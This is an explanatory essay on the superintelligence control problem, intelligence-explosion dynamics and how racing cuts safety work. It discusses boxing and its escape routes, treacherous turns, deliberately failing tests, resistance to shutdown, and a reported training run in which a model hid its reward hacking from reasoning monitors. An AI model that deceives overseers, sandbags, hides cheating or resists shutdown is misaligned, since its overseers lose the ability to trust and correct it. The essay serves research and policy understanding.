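# The control problem for superintelligence and how racing can reduce the effort spent on it

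## What is the control problem?

The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend, even after they can no longer correct it by force. A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every cognitive field. None exists yet, but several competing developers (the companies, state projects and other bodies that build the most capable AI) are working towards one. Solving the control problem takes work, and a developer in a hurry may do less of it than it would if its rivals slowed down too.

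The terms "superintelligence" and "control problem" owe their current use largely to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford. Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean a system that could replace people in virtually every field and outdo the best of them. A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because its skill is limited to chess. A superintelligence might be a mind like a human one that runs much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It might also consist of a great many smaller minds working together, or it might be better in kind, as far above human thought as human thought is above a chimpanzee's. Bostrom argued that any one of these could build the others faster than people could, so the differences matter little for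 the question of control.

Economists speak of a principal–agent problem when one party (the principal) appoints another (the agent) and cannot be sure that the agent will act in its interest. Bostrom pointed out that the sponsor of a superintelligence project faces this problem twice. First, the project's scientists and programmers might be careless or disloyal. The known remedies, such as background checks and independent auditors, slow the work down, and Bostrom warned that a project in a close, winner-takes-all competition may skimp on them. Second, the superintelligence itself might not act in the sponsor's interest, which Bostrom called the control problem. Ordinary management relies on a supervisor who can understand what the employee is doing, but nobody could count on understanding what a superintelligence is doing.

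Nothing in the definition requires the makers' intentions to be good. A dictator whose superintelligence obeyed every order would have solved the control problem, and everyone else would still be in danger. (Engineers also use the phrase "AI control" for a set of oversight techniques, such as the monitoring that Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists under that heading, and those are a separate subject.)

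### Two families of solution

Bostrom sorted the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. A system has a goal in this sense if it reliably picks actions that bring about some outcome, and it need not have feelings. Alignment, the word most researchers now use, means giving an AI system goals that match what its makers intend, so it is a form of motivation selection.

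Boxing is the simplest example of capability control. The makers run the system on a computer with no network connection and no robotic arms, and let it communicate only through a narrow channel such as a text terminal. Bostrom thought boxing was easy to do, worked with most kinds of AI, and was unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. Its main weakness is that the system is useless unless somebody reads its answers, and a superintelligence might persuade or trick that person into letting it out. The makers could narrow the channel further, down to single yes-or-no answers, but each restriction makes the system less useful. The box may also have weaknesses that nobody has thought of. For example, a computer with no transmitter can still give off radio waves as electrons move through its circuits, so the box needs a metal mesh around it. Bostrom took this unexpected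 weakness as a reason to expect others.

Boxing has a further limit when there is more than one developer. *Superintelligence 13*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, argues that boxing and similar methods mostly stall a superintelligence and offer no safe way to use its full abilities. Somebody less careful can then overtake the boxed system with an unboxed one. Bostrom similarly noted that if developers deliberately kept a system slow or ignorant, an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and capability rises very quickly, would just start elsewhere a little later. He also discussed tripwires, automatic tests that shut a system down at signs of dangerous activity. These add no safety if impatient managers switch the system back on.

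If a superintelligence had the right goals, nobody would need to confine it. The most obvious way to give it goals is to write them down, which Bostrom called direct specification. His example is the three laws that Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots in 1942. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Suppose a programmer reads this as "minimise the chance of harm to anyone". The robot could always take some action that changes that chance slightly, so it would never get to the second law (obey orders) or the third (protect itself). The programmer would also have to decide how to weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many, and whether stopping a sadist harms him. Human law copes with vague wording because judges apply common sense and legislators can revise a bad statute. Bostrom thought that humans probably couldn't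 write a complex set of rules that covers every circumstance and works on the first attempt.

Specifying an outcome instead of rules has a similar problem. A system with the goal "make us smile" could paralyse people's facial muscles into a permanent grin. If its makers add that it must not interfere with the muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation. Developers now rarely write a model's goals as code. They train the model by rewarding outputs that score well, so the difficulty is now in choosing what to reward rather than how to word the rule.

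Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, restated the problem in *Human Compatible* (2019) as a mistake in how the field defines success. Researchers call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its objectives, and then they give it an objective. If that objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine does more damage in pursuing it. Russell proposed building machines whose actions achieve *our* objectives, and which start out uncertain what those are and learn about them from human behaviour. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, whereas an uncertain one can treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something wrong. Russell's proposal is still a form of motivation selection, and one difficulty with it is that people act against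 their own preferences and disagree with each other. Another is that the machine has less reason to defer to people as it becomes more certain that it knows what they want.

### Why the problem is hard

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so even a very intelligent machine might not see what is worth doing. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any goal. A system could use superhuman planning to count grains of sand on a beach or calculate the digits of pi. The thesis concerns only what is possible, and it would still be true if every actual AI turned out to be benevolent. Bostrom argued separately that such goals are likely, because simple goals are easier to program than human ones. A few lines of code can calculate digits of pi, but nobody knows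 how to write code that measures human flourishing. This argument is weaker now that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can discuss flourishing at length. The orthogonality thesis still applies to them, because a system can know what people value without having it as a goal.

Bostrom gave a reason to doubt that a system would pursue a strange goal modestly enough to be harmless. He argued that some things help with almost any goal, an idea he called instrumental convergence. A system that calculates digits of pi, for example, has a reason to resist being shut down or given a new goal, because either would stop the calculation. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, which would let it calculate more digits. It needs no malice or survival instinct to have these reasons. Even a system that cared only about one small region of space could use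 resources from far outside it, for instance to fortify the region. People could be an obstacle to such systems because they might threaten the goal and they use the same resources. Bostrom added that a system may not find it worthwhile to take more resources if it faces equally strong rivals or lacks the technology to gather them easily. The argument is therefore strongest for a system far more capable than everything around it.

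Testing may not reveal that an AI has bad goals, though it is how engineers would expect to find such a fault in most technologies. They would run the AI in a closed environment and release it once it had behaved well for long enough. But if a system with bad goals is intelligent enough to understand its situation, it has as much reason to behave well during the test as a system with good goals, because good behaviour gets it released. It might also fail some tests on purpose to avoid alarming people with how capable it has become. Bostrom called the moment when such a system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

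The turn can come without any earlier deceit. Bostrom imagined a system with the goal of making its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do that only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Once it is capable enough, it finds that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain works better. Its earlier good behaviour was genuine, but the sponsor could not have used it to predict what came next. Good behaviour is still some evidence of good goals in a system too weak to plan a deception or to find the electrode strategy. That evidence becomes weaker as capability rises, which is when developers most need it.

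The problem is more serious because developers may not be able to learn from their failures the way they do with weaker systems. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent people from replacing it or changing those goals, so such a failure would happen at most once. His conclusion depends on the system gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to overcome all opposition. People might get another chance if several systems of similar strength held each other in check. But nobody can count on that, so developers need a working method of control before a system becomes superintelligent, and it has to work in the first one that does.

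### Safety research, capability research and racing

Because the solution has to come first, it matters how developers divide their effort between capability research and safety research. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research, which includes work on the control problem, makes them less likely to cause harm or escape control. Some work does both. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. But studying whether a model hides its mistakes adds little that a customer would pay for, and it uses researchers and computers that could have gone into the next model. Racing means developing as fast as possible to beat rivals. A developer that races has to match its rivals' pace in capability research, and nothing ensures that safety research keeps up.

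Present methods do not solve the control problem, and a 2026 result from Google suggests why. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that text to catch cheating. One common form is reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The run was small and was not used in any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report.

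During training, open talk of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while the features of its solutions that go with cheating became 26% more common. Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have missed this increase and concluded that the model was cheating much less. The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start, and 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where Google had removed the reasoning from view, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

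The penalty discouraged certain words, and training removed them while the conduct continued. This could happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. It falls far short of a treacherous turn, but in both cases the evidence available to the overseers looks better while the behaviour gets worse. Dragan and Popa offered the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Leaving the reasoning alone helps to keep it informative, but does not stop the shortcuts.

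### Can we assume that somebody will solve it?

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, thinks people worry too much about the control problem. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, accepted that nobody has a solution yet, but distinguished between two sorts of unsolved problem. In the first sort, no trend in technology points to a solution. Fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous is an example, and it would be odd to start building cages to hold one. In the second sort, current progress makes it reasonable to plan for a solution. The best electric car of 2015 went 435 kilometres on a charge, and although nobody could yet build a battery good for 600, city planners could sensibly place charging stations on the assumption that somebody would. Agar thought the control problem was of the second sort. He expected the solution to come from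 progress in AI itself, so delaying AI would delay the solution along with benefits such as better cancer treatment.

Agar granted that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that had formed the goal of wiping them out, but he denied that progress in AI is likely to produce one, because the ability to act in the world comes by degrees. He argued that the first AI systems that act on their own will be clumsy. If a floor-cleaning robot starts to ram people, or a system for cancer research starts to recommend tobacco and sunbeds, somebody will notice and fix the fault. Programmers can rewrite a system's code, whereas parents cannot do the same with a difficult teenager. By the time AI agents become sophisticated, they will have gone through many rounds of correction, and there will be many of them to restrain any bad ones.

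Google's episode partly supports this. Engineers found a fault in a fairly weak system, without much harm, and could learn from it. But Agar describes programmers who notice bad behaviour and then correct it, whereas in Google's run the attempted correction made the bad behaviour harder to notice. His comparison with parents is also dated, because a modern model has no offending line of code to rewrite. Its behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers adjusted during training, and developers correct it mostly by training it further.

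A more basic reply comes from the battery example. Agar remarked that battery designers need only continue the kind of work they already do. The planner's confidence therefore depends on designers doing that work, which car makers pay for because buyers compare ranges. If the designers all moved to another line of business, the planner would have no reason to expect 600 kilometres. Similarly, it is reasonable to expect a solution to the control problem only if enough people work on it early enough. Bostrom gave a similar answer to a journalist, in an article that the Oxford Martin School carries. He said his optimism depended partly on how many of the cleverest people would take up the problem, and partly on how hard it turns out to be, which nobody will know until somebody has solved it.

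Buyers can check a car's range but have no comparable way to check whether an AI system several generations from now will still do what its makers intend. The market therefore gives developers a weaker reason to pay for work on control. A developer that assumes a solution will be found has even less reason to do so. Agar's argument also depends on AI staying clumsy long enough for repeated rounds of correction, and an intelligence explosion could make that stage short.

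## Why would an intelligence explosion leave little time to solve it?

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would do the work of improving AI, and each improvement would speed up the next. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, sketched the idea in 1959 and set it out more fully in 1965.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. This is close to what Bostrom later called a superintelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would be even better designers, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded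 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

People who quote the passage sometimes leave out that condition, as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* does, but it amounts to the control problem. Good hoped that people could ask the machine how to control it, but they could rely on its answer only if it were already honest and cooperative. A machine with bad goals would have a reason to give plausible advice that didn't work. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good had written that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people, which Bostrom calls motivation selection. Either way, people need to have solved the problem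 before the first such machine starts work on its successors. Good added in 1965 that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess, so the people in charge might not understand what they were trying to control.

Good believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not asking anyone to slow down. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does little to weaken his argument. A more serious gap is that "could design a better machine" leaves open how much better the next machine would be and how long it would take to build. If each generation were 1% better and took ten years, improvement would be too slow to count as an explosion.

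### Bostrom's formula and the three speeds of takeoff

Bostrom tried to fill this gap with a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so it is high when a lot of effort yields little. Bostrom did not say how to measure either quantity, but the formula still helps show what an explosion requires.

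If people do all the designing, and their effort and the recalcitrance both stay constant, capability rises by the same amount every year. If the AI does the designing instead, the effort grows in proportion to its capability. With constant recalcitrance, capability then doubles at regular intervals, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before. But if recalcitrance doubles whenever capability doubles, the two effects cancel out and capability again rises by the same amount every year, even though the AI does all the designing.

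Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of his chapter, shows how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent perhaps 0.5% of their working hours using it, they would save about 0.05% of their time. Google's next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast, which nobody would notice. The feedback becomes noticeable only when a product does a large part of the work of making its next version.

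Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise as AI neared human level, because success would attract money and talent and the system would then start to contribute. He also expected recalcitrance to be low because, for example, a project could buy more computers, or a system that had just learned to read well could absorb the contents of the internet. *Superintelligence 6* questions whether such easy gains would still be available, since developers would probably have used them to reach human level. This has happened with reading, as language models take in a huge amount of text during training, well before they match people at most things. The case for an explosion therefore depends mainly on AI doing more and more of the research.

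The takeoff period is the time from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Bostrom instead measured it from AI roughly as capable as an ordinary adult to AI far more capable than all of humanity combined, and he distinguished three speeds of takeoff.

A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so people could try one approach to control after another, train new experts, negotiate treaties and build the means to enforce them. Bostrom thought a takeoff this slow was improbable. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which leaves time to respond with existing institutions and security systems but not to develop new ones. One of the economic models discussed later uses a takeoff period of 18 months, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so nobody could deliberate, and the outcome would depend on what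 people had prepared beforehand.

Other writers define fast and slow takeoffs differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff of months fast and one of years slow, so two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be "fast" may expect the same thing. The length of the takeoff matters more than the label. Even a moderate takeoff would give governments very little time to act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the world would have to make decisions far faster than its institutions were designed to, without time for long deliberation or trial and error.

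### Generation time

The simplest growth models treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system can't contribute to research until it is built. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time. It varies widely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, finding a better way to train a model takes months, and an AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds.

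Ord uses the generation time to examine the most dramatic prediction in the literature, growth towards a vertical asymptote, where capability passes every finite level before some particular date. The claim is that such a curve could fit real progress for a while, until some limit takes over. Hardly anyone expects growth to follow it all the way.

Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist, gave an example in 1985. In it, computers have been doubling in speed every two years when AI researchers running on them take over the work of making them faster. The first doubling still takes two years, but the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

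Ord shows that the asymptote comes from the shrinking generation time, not the growing size of the improvements. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, such as a week, only a finite number of them fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite.

If capability starts at 2 and each generation takes a year and adds the square of the current level, capability goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in four years. This growth is very fast, but it has no asymptote. If the same rule operated continuously, capability would pass every finite level within six months. An asymptote also appears if each generation adds only one unit but takes half as long as the one before. Generation times must shrink quickly enough, however. Generations that take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, add up to an unlimited total, so they produce no asymptote.

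The yearly example grows faster than exponentially but has no vertical asymptote. The usual economic models exclude this kind of growth, because in them any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord argues that we should normally expect this kind of growth once the length of the loop is included. He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, and describes how an explosion might go instead. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. Then generation times reach a floor and growth settles into a new, much faster exponential, until capability levels off at some limit.

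This is only mildly reassuring. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the world would get a decade of progress every year. Safety research, discussion inside AI companies and public understanding would probably not speed up as much. Larger jumps between releases would also remove the chance to learn from the faults of moderately powerful systems, the kind of learning Agar relied on. A single system with bad goals could corrupt all its successors. A lead of a few months over a rival would also become a much larger gap in capability, which gives each developer more reason to want that lead.

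### What a fixed safety check costs

The generation time also affects how much being careful slows a developer down. Suppose a developer's first generation takes 12 months and, to keep the arithmetic simple, each later one takes half as long as the one before. Five generations then take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, or 23.25 months in total. If each generation also needs a three-month safety check, and work on the next cannot begin until the check is over, the total rises to 38.25 months.

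| Generation | Development (months) | With the check (months) | Check as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 20% |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 33% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 80% |
| All five | 23.25 | 38.25 | 39% |

The check takes the same amount of time for each generation, but that is 20% of the first generation's time and 80% of the fifth's. A fixed check therefore takes up the largest share of development time when progress is fastest, which is also when the systems are most capable and a mistake would matter most.

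Suppose two developers start together and only one runs the checks. The other finishes its fifth generation after 23.25 months, while the careful developer is still checking its second. If progress were slower, the careful developer would fall much less far behind. If every generation took 12 months, the developer without checks would finish its fifth after five years, just as the careful one completed its fourth.

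A fixed check also sets a minimum time between generations. However quickly AI did the development work, new generations could not arrive more than once every three months, so by Ord's reasoning there could be no vertical asymptote.

The developer could instead make each check last a quarter of the development time. It would then finish in about 29 months, but the fifth check would last less than six days. Whether six days is enough depends on the check. Automated tests run faster as computers improve, and AI systems might take over some of the safety research. But checking how a system behaves over several months of ordinary use would still take several months.

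### What could prevent an explosion

Research tends to get harder as a field uses up its easier ideas. The economist Charles Jones built this into a model of growth in 1995, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it. As Ord explains, these models depend mainly on two numbers. The first, λ (lambda), measures how much extra researchers help. It is at most 1, and usually less, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The second, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

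Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and colleagues have applied the model to AI that can do research as well as a person. Their version tracks the efficiency of AI software, which is how much AI labour a given stock of computers can supply. Better software lets more AI researchers run on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. If the stock of chips stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to efficiency raised to the power 1 + λ − β. Efficiency therefore grows faster than exponentially if λ is larger than β, and slower than exponentially if λ is smaller.

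If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, for example, the power is 1.3, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 19% less time than the last. If β is 1 instead, the power is 0.7, and each doubling takes about 23% longer. Progress can therefore speed up even as ideas get harder to find, because the number of AI researchers also grows. But an explosion can't be assumed, since a modest change in β can turn acceleration into slowdown. Ord notes that the available measurements are rough and noisy, which makes them least useful near this borderline.

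Davidson's model may understate what could happen, because AI could work on becoming more intelligent as well as cheaper to run. The model may also overstate it, because much recent progress has come from training models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. Ord suggests that even unlimited efficiency might not produce skill in areas that lack such a check.

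Experiments are another limit, because AI researchers need computers and time to test their ideas. If a project is held up waiting for a training run, adding a million AI researchers will mostly lengthen the queue. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer cited in *Superintelligence 6*, similarly argued that faster thought would soon be held up by slower processes. *When AI builds itself*, released in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists chip production, electricity grids and the connections between chips among the things that could hold progress back.

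Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the remaining 20% at their old speed, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the gain could not exceed fivefold. To get much beyond that, AI has to take over the remaining human work, or people have to find a way to do without it. This is a problem for a developer worried about control, because some of that work is checking what the AI has done.

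Some critics argue from the historical record. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that no AI had ever shown sustained self-improvement without human help, and that people made every big advance in model design between 2023 and 2025. He added that progress was becoming more expensive. Annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on a common multiple-choice test of knowledge fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The test is a poor measure of whether progress is slowing, because scores can't exceed 100% and gains have to shrink as models approach the top. The point about self-improvement is stronger, but sixty years of failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because for nearly all of that time no machine could do any useful part of AI research.

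Experts interpret the same facts differently, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research. Some see the growing use of AI in the leading companies as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with a rapid acceleration that people would struggle to understand or control. Others see it as a fairly ordinary extension of the software tools that researchers already use.

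### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Anthropic has released the most detailed figures. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In March 2026 the company asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because software developers are known to overestimate how much AI helps them.

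Progress has been faster on some narrower tests. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 its best model made the code about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But the goal and scoring were fixed in advance, and the company warned against reading the result as a speed-up of real training.

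Choosing what to work on has proved harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had models suggest a next step. Another model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

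Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was more cautious in October 2026. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, but found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved.

The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded quite different a few weeks later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that, in an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Here the phrase covered AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, though it usually suggests an AI that rebuilds itself. Faisal (2026) noted in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran on its own.

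Both statements can be true, because AI could help greatly with particular jobs without making the whole process much faster. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining four releases between 13 October and 18 November, all variants of Gemini 4 with different trade-offs between speed and depth. A company can release models more often without its best model improving any faster. Things may have changed between October and late November, but a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an assessment of the whole research process.

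Google's finding that partial automation brought no overall speed-up also helps explain why the share of code written by AI is a bad measure of research speed. For example, people on a project might spend 30% of the time writing code, 30% deciding what to do and reviewing the results, and 40% waiting for experiments to finish. If AI writes all the code instantly, its share rises to 100%, but the project still takes 70% of the original time, so it runs only 1.4 times as fast. If the extra code adds a third to the time spent deciding and reviewing, the project runs only 1.25 times as fast. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. Some of the extra code also goes into jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as fixing old bugs, which may be worthwhile without bringing the next model any closer.

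Forecasts are even less settled than the measurements. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how quickly opinions can change. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Anthropic thinks AI will most likely do most of the development work while people continue to set the direction and judge the results. It does not think it inevitable that AI will build its own successors unaided, but says this could happen before most institutions are ready.

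Anthropic bases part of its case on a trend measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later, and was recently doubling roughly every four months. Anthropic expected it to reach weeks in 2027. Ord warns against using this measure to detect an intelligence explosion, because a model that never made a mistake on the kinds of task in METR's test would have an infinite score but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

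Ord doubts that a short run of measurements could show where growth is heading. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than an exponential, but this could lead to an asymptote, steady fast growth or a plateau. He suggests requiring the leading developers to report their generation times, which would show whether the loop was getting shorter. At present, a developer could be some way into a takeoff before it had clear evidence of one. If it waited for that evidence before expanding its safety research, it would lose some of the time it needed.

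## Why would rivals cut safety work they know they need?

A developer can believe that the control problem is serious and still do less safety work than it thinks wise. It bears all the expense and delay of its own safety research, but a lower chance of catastrophe benefits everyone, including its rivals. It may also fear that if it falls behind, somebody less careful will build superintelligence first and its own caution will have achieved nothing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that competition between the United States and China could become a race to the bottom on both safety practices and the rules that govern them.

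### How racing reduces safety work

Racing leaves less time for safety research, and money can't always make up for the lost time. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom pointed out that safety work may be harder than capability work to divide among many people, so doubling the number of safety researchers might not halve the time needed. He also thought that AI safety research was probably growing faster than capability research. If it kept doing so during a delay, each extra year would raise the share of effort going into safety. Researchers do need a system to exist before they can study its faults. They also need developers to pause while they study it, which is hard to do in a race.

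Safety research also competes with other work for computers and staff. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lists three uses for a developer's chips: serving customers, capability research and safety research. A developer could protect its safety research by serving fewer customers, but customers bring in money for the next model. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and found that each firm puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter.

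Even when research finds a possible danger, dealing with it may mean a delay. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives an example from the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to wait for more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test. The government continued partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. Rivalry can't be the whole explanation, though, because the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war.

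Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. Waiting makes sense if a faulty product would hurt mainly its seller, but it offers little protection against a system that escapes control, which would also harm the firm that waited.

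A race can also favour designs that are faster but harder to control. Suppose a developer reads its models' written reasoning to catch cheating, then finds that they could reason more efficiently in strings of numbers that nobody can interpret. Switching would remove a means of oversight, but the developer would fall behind if it refused and a rival had already switched. This choice could do more lasting damage than a cut in the safety budget, because all later safety research would have to deal with the more opaque design.

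Rivals also have reasons to keep their results secret. Physicists in several countries published major findings on nuclear fission in open journals, but Emery-Xu and colleagues say that American scientists began to conceal theirs around 1940, as a bomb came to look achievable. Bostrom suggested that secrecy might harm safety research more than capability research. A developer can fool itself about its system's safety more easily than about its capabilities, on which it gets plenty of objective feedback. Outsiders could correct its optimism about safety, but only if they can examine the system.

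### When winning rules out safety

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up to build a system safely, which may be money, time, computing power or performance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that some analysts in policy circles describe rigorous safety testing as an alignment tax that the United States cannot bear in its competition with China.

Whether a developer can do safety work without losing the race depends on its lead. Bostrom imagined a control method that takes six months to design, install and test, and that nobody can start on until the rest of the AI works. A developer with a ten-month lead could use this method and still finish first. With a two-month lead, it would finish four months behind a rival that skipped the work. It would have to either use a system it could not control or give up the lead to a rival that might do the same.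 If the race were close enough, a developer could not win while using any safety method that took extra time or reduced performance.

A loss of performance could matter as much as a delay. In another of Bostrom's examples, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, so its developer would need about a hundred times as many computers to keep up. A developer far enough ahead could accept the slower AI for a while and use the time to look for a control method that slows the AI less, or to get other developers to agree not to launch the unsafe kind.

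Bostrom was writing about whether developers should publish their code and scientific results. If everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in their computers and data, so he expected more of them to be close to the front. That would make it harder for the leader to pause and more likely that some developer would be willing to go ahead without safeguards. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 19% with two developers, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Real decisions would not be independent, since one developer's haste could encourage the others. Bostrom still favoured openness about safety techniques, as long as it did not reveal too much about how to build the systems.

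### Safety findings help rivals too

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for others and it is hard to stop anyone from benefiting. Street lighting is one example, and safety research is often another. Once somebody publishes a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving people, every developer can use it. A developer that keeps the method to itself still protects its rivals to some extent, because a catastrophe it avoids would have harmed them too.

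Suppose a safety project costs $100 million and reduces the chance of catastrophe by enough to be worth $40 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $200 million, so they should pay for it if they can act as a group. A developer acting alone would spend $100 million to gain $40 million. If one did, the other four would get the benefit free and could spend the savings on capability research. The rest of the world would also gain, perhaps far more than the developers, but would pay them nothing.

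This problem affects capability research less, because a developer can often keep a better training method secret long enough to sell a better model. Keeping a safety finding secret brings in much less income, unless customers can see that the product has improved.

Developers have a stronger reason to share existing safety findings than to fund new safety research. Sharing usually takes few resources, and a developer is safer if its rivals are less likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer may hesitate if the finding would lower a rival's alignment tax and help that rival go faster, or would reveal how its own system works. But we should still expect developers to underfund safety research more than they withhold its results. Bostrom thought that outside researchers and their funders might put a larger share of their effort into safety, because they have less to gain from making AI more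 powerful.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of these incentives, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to take any value between 0 and μ. The team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

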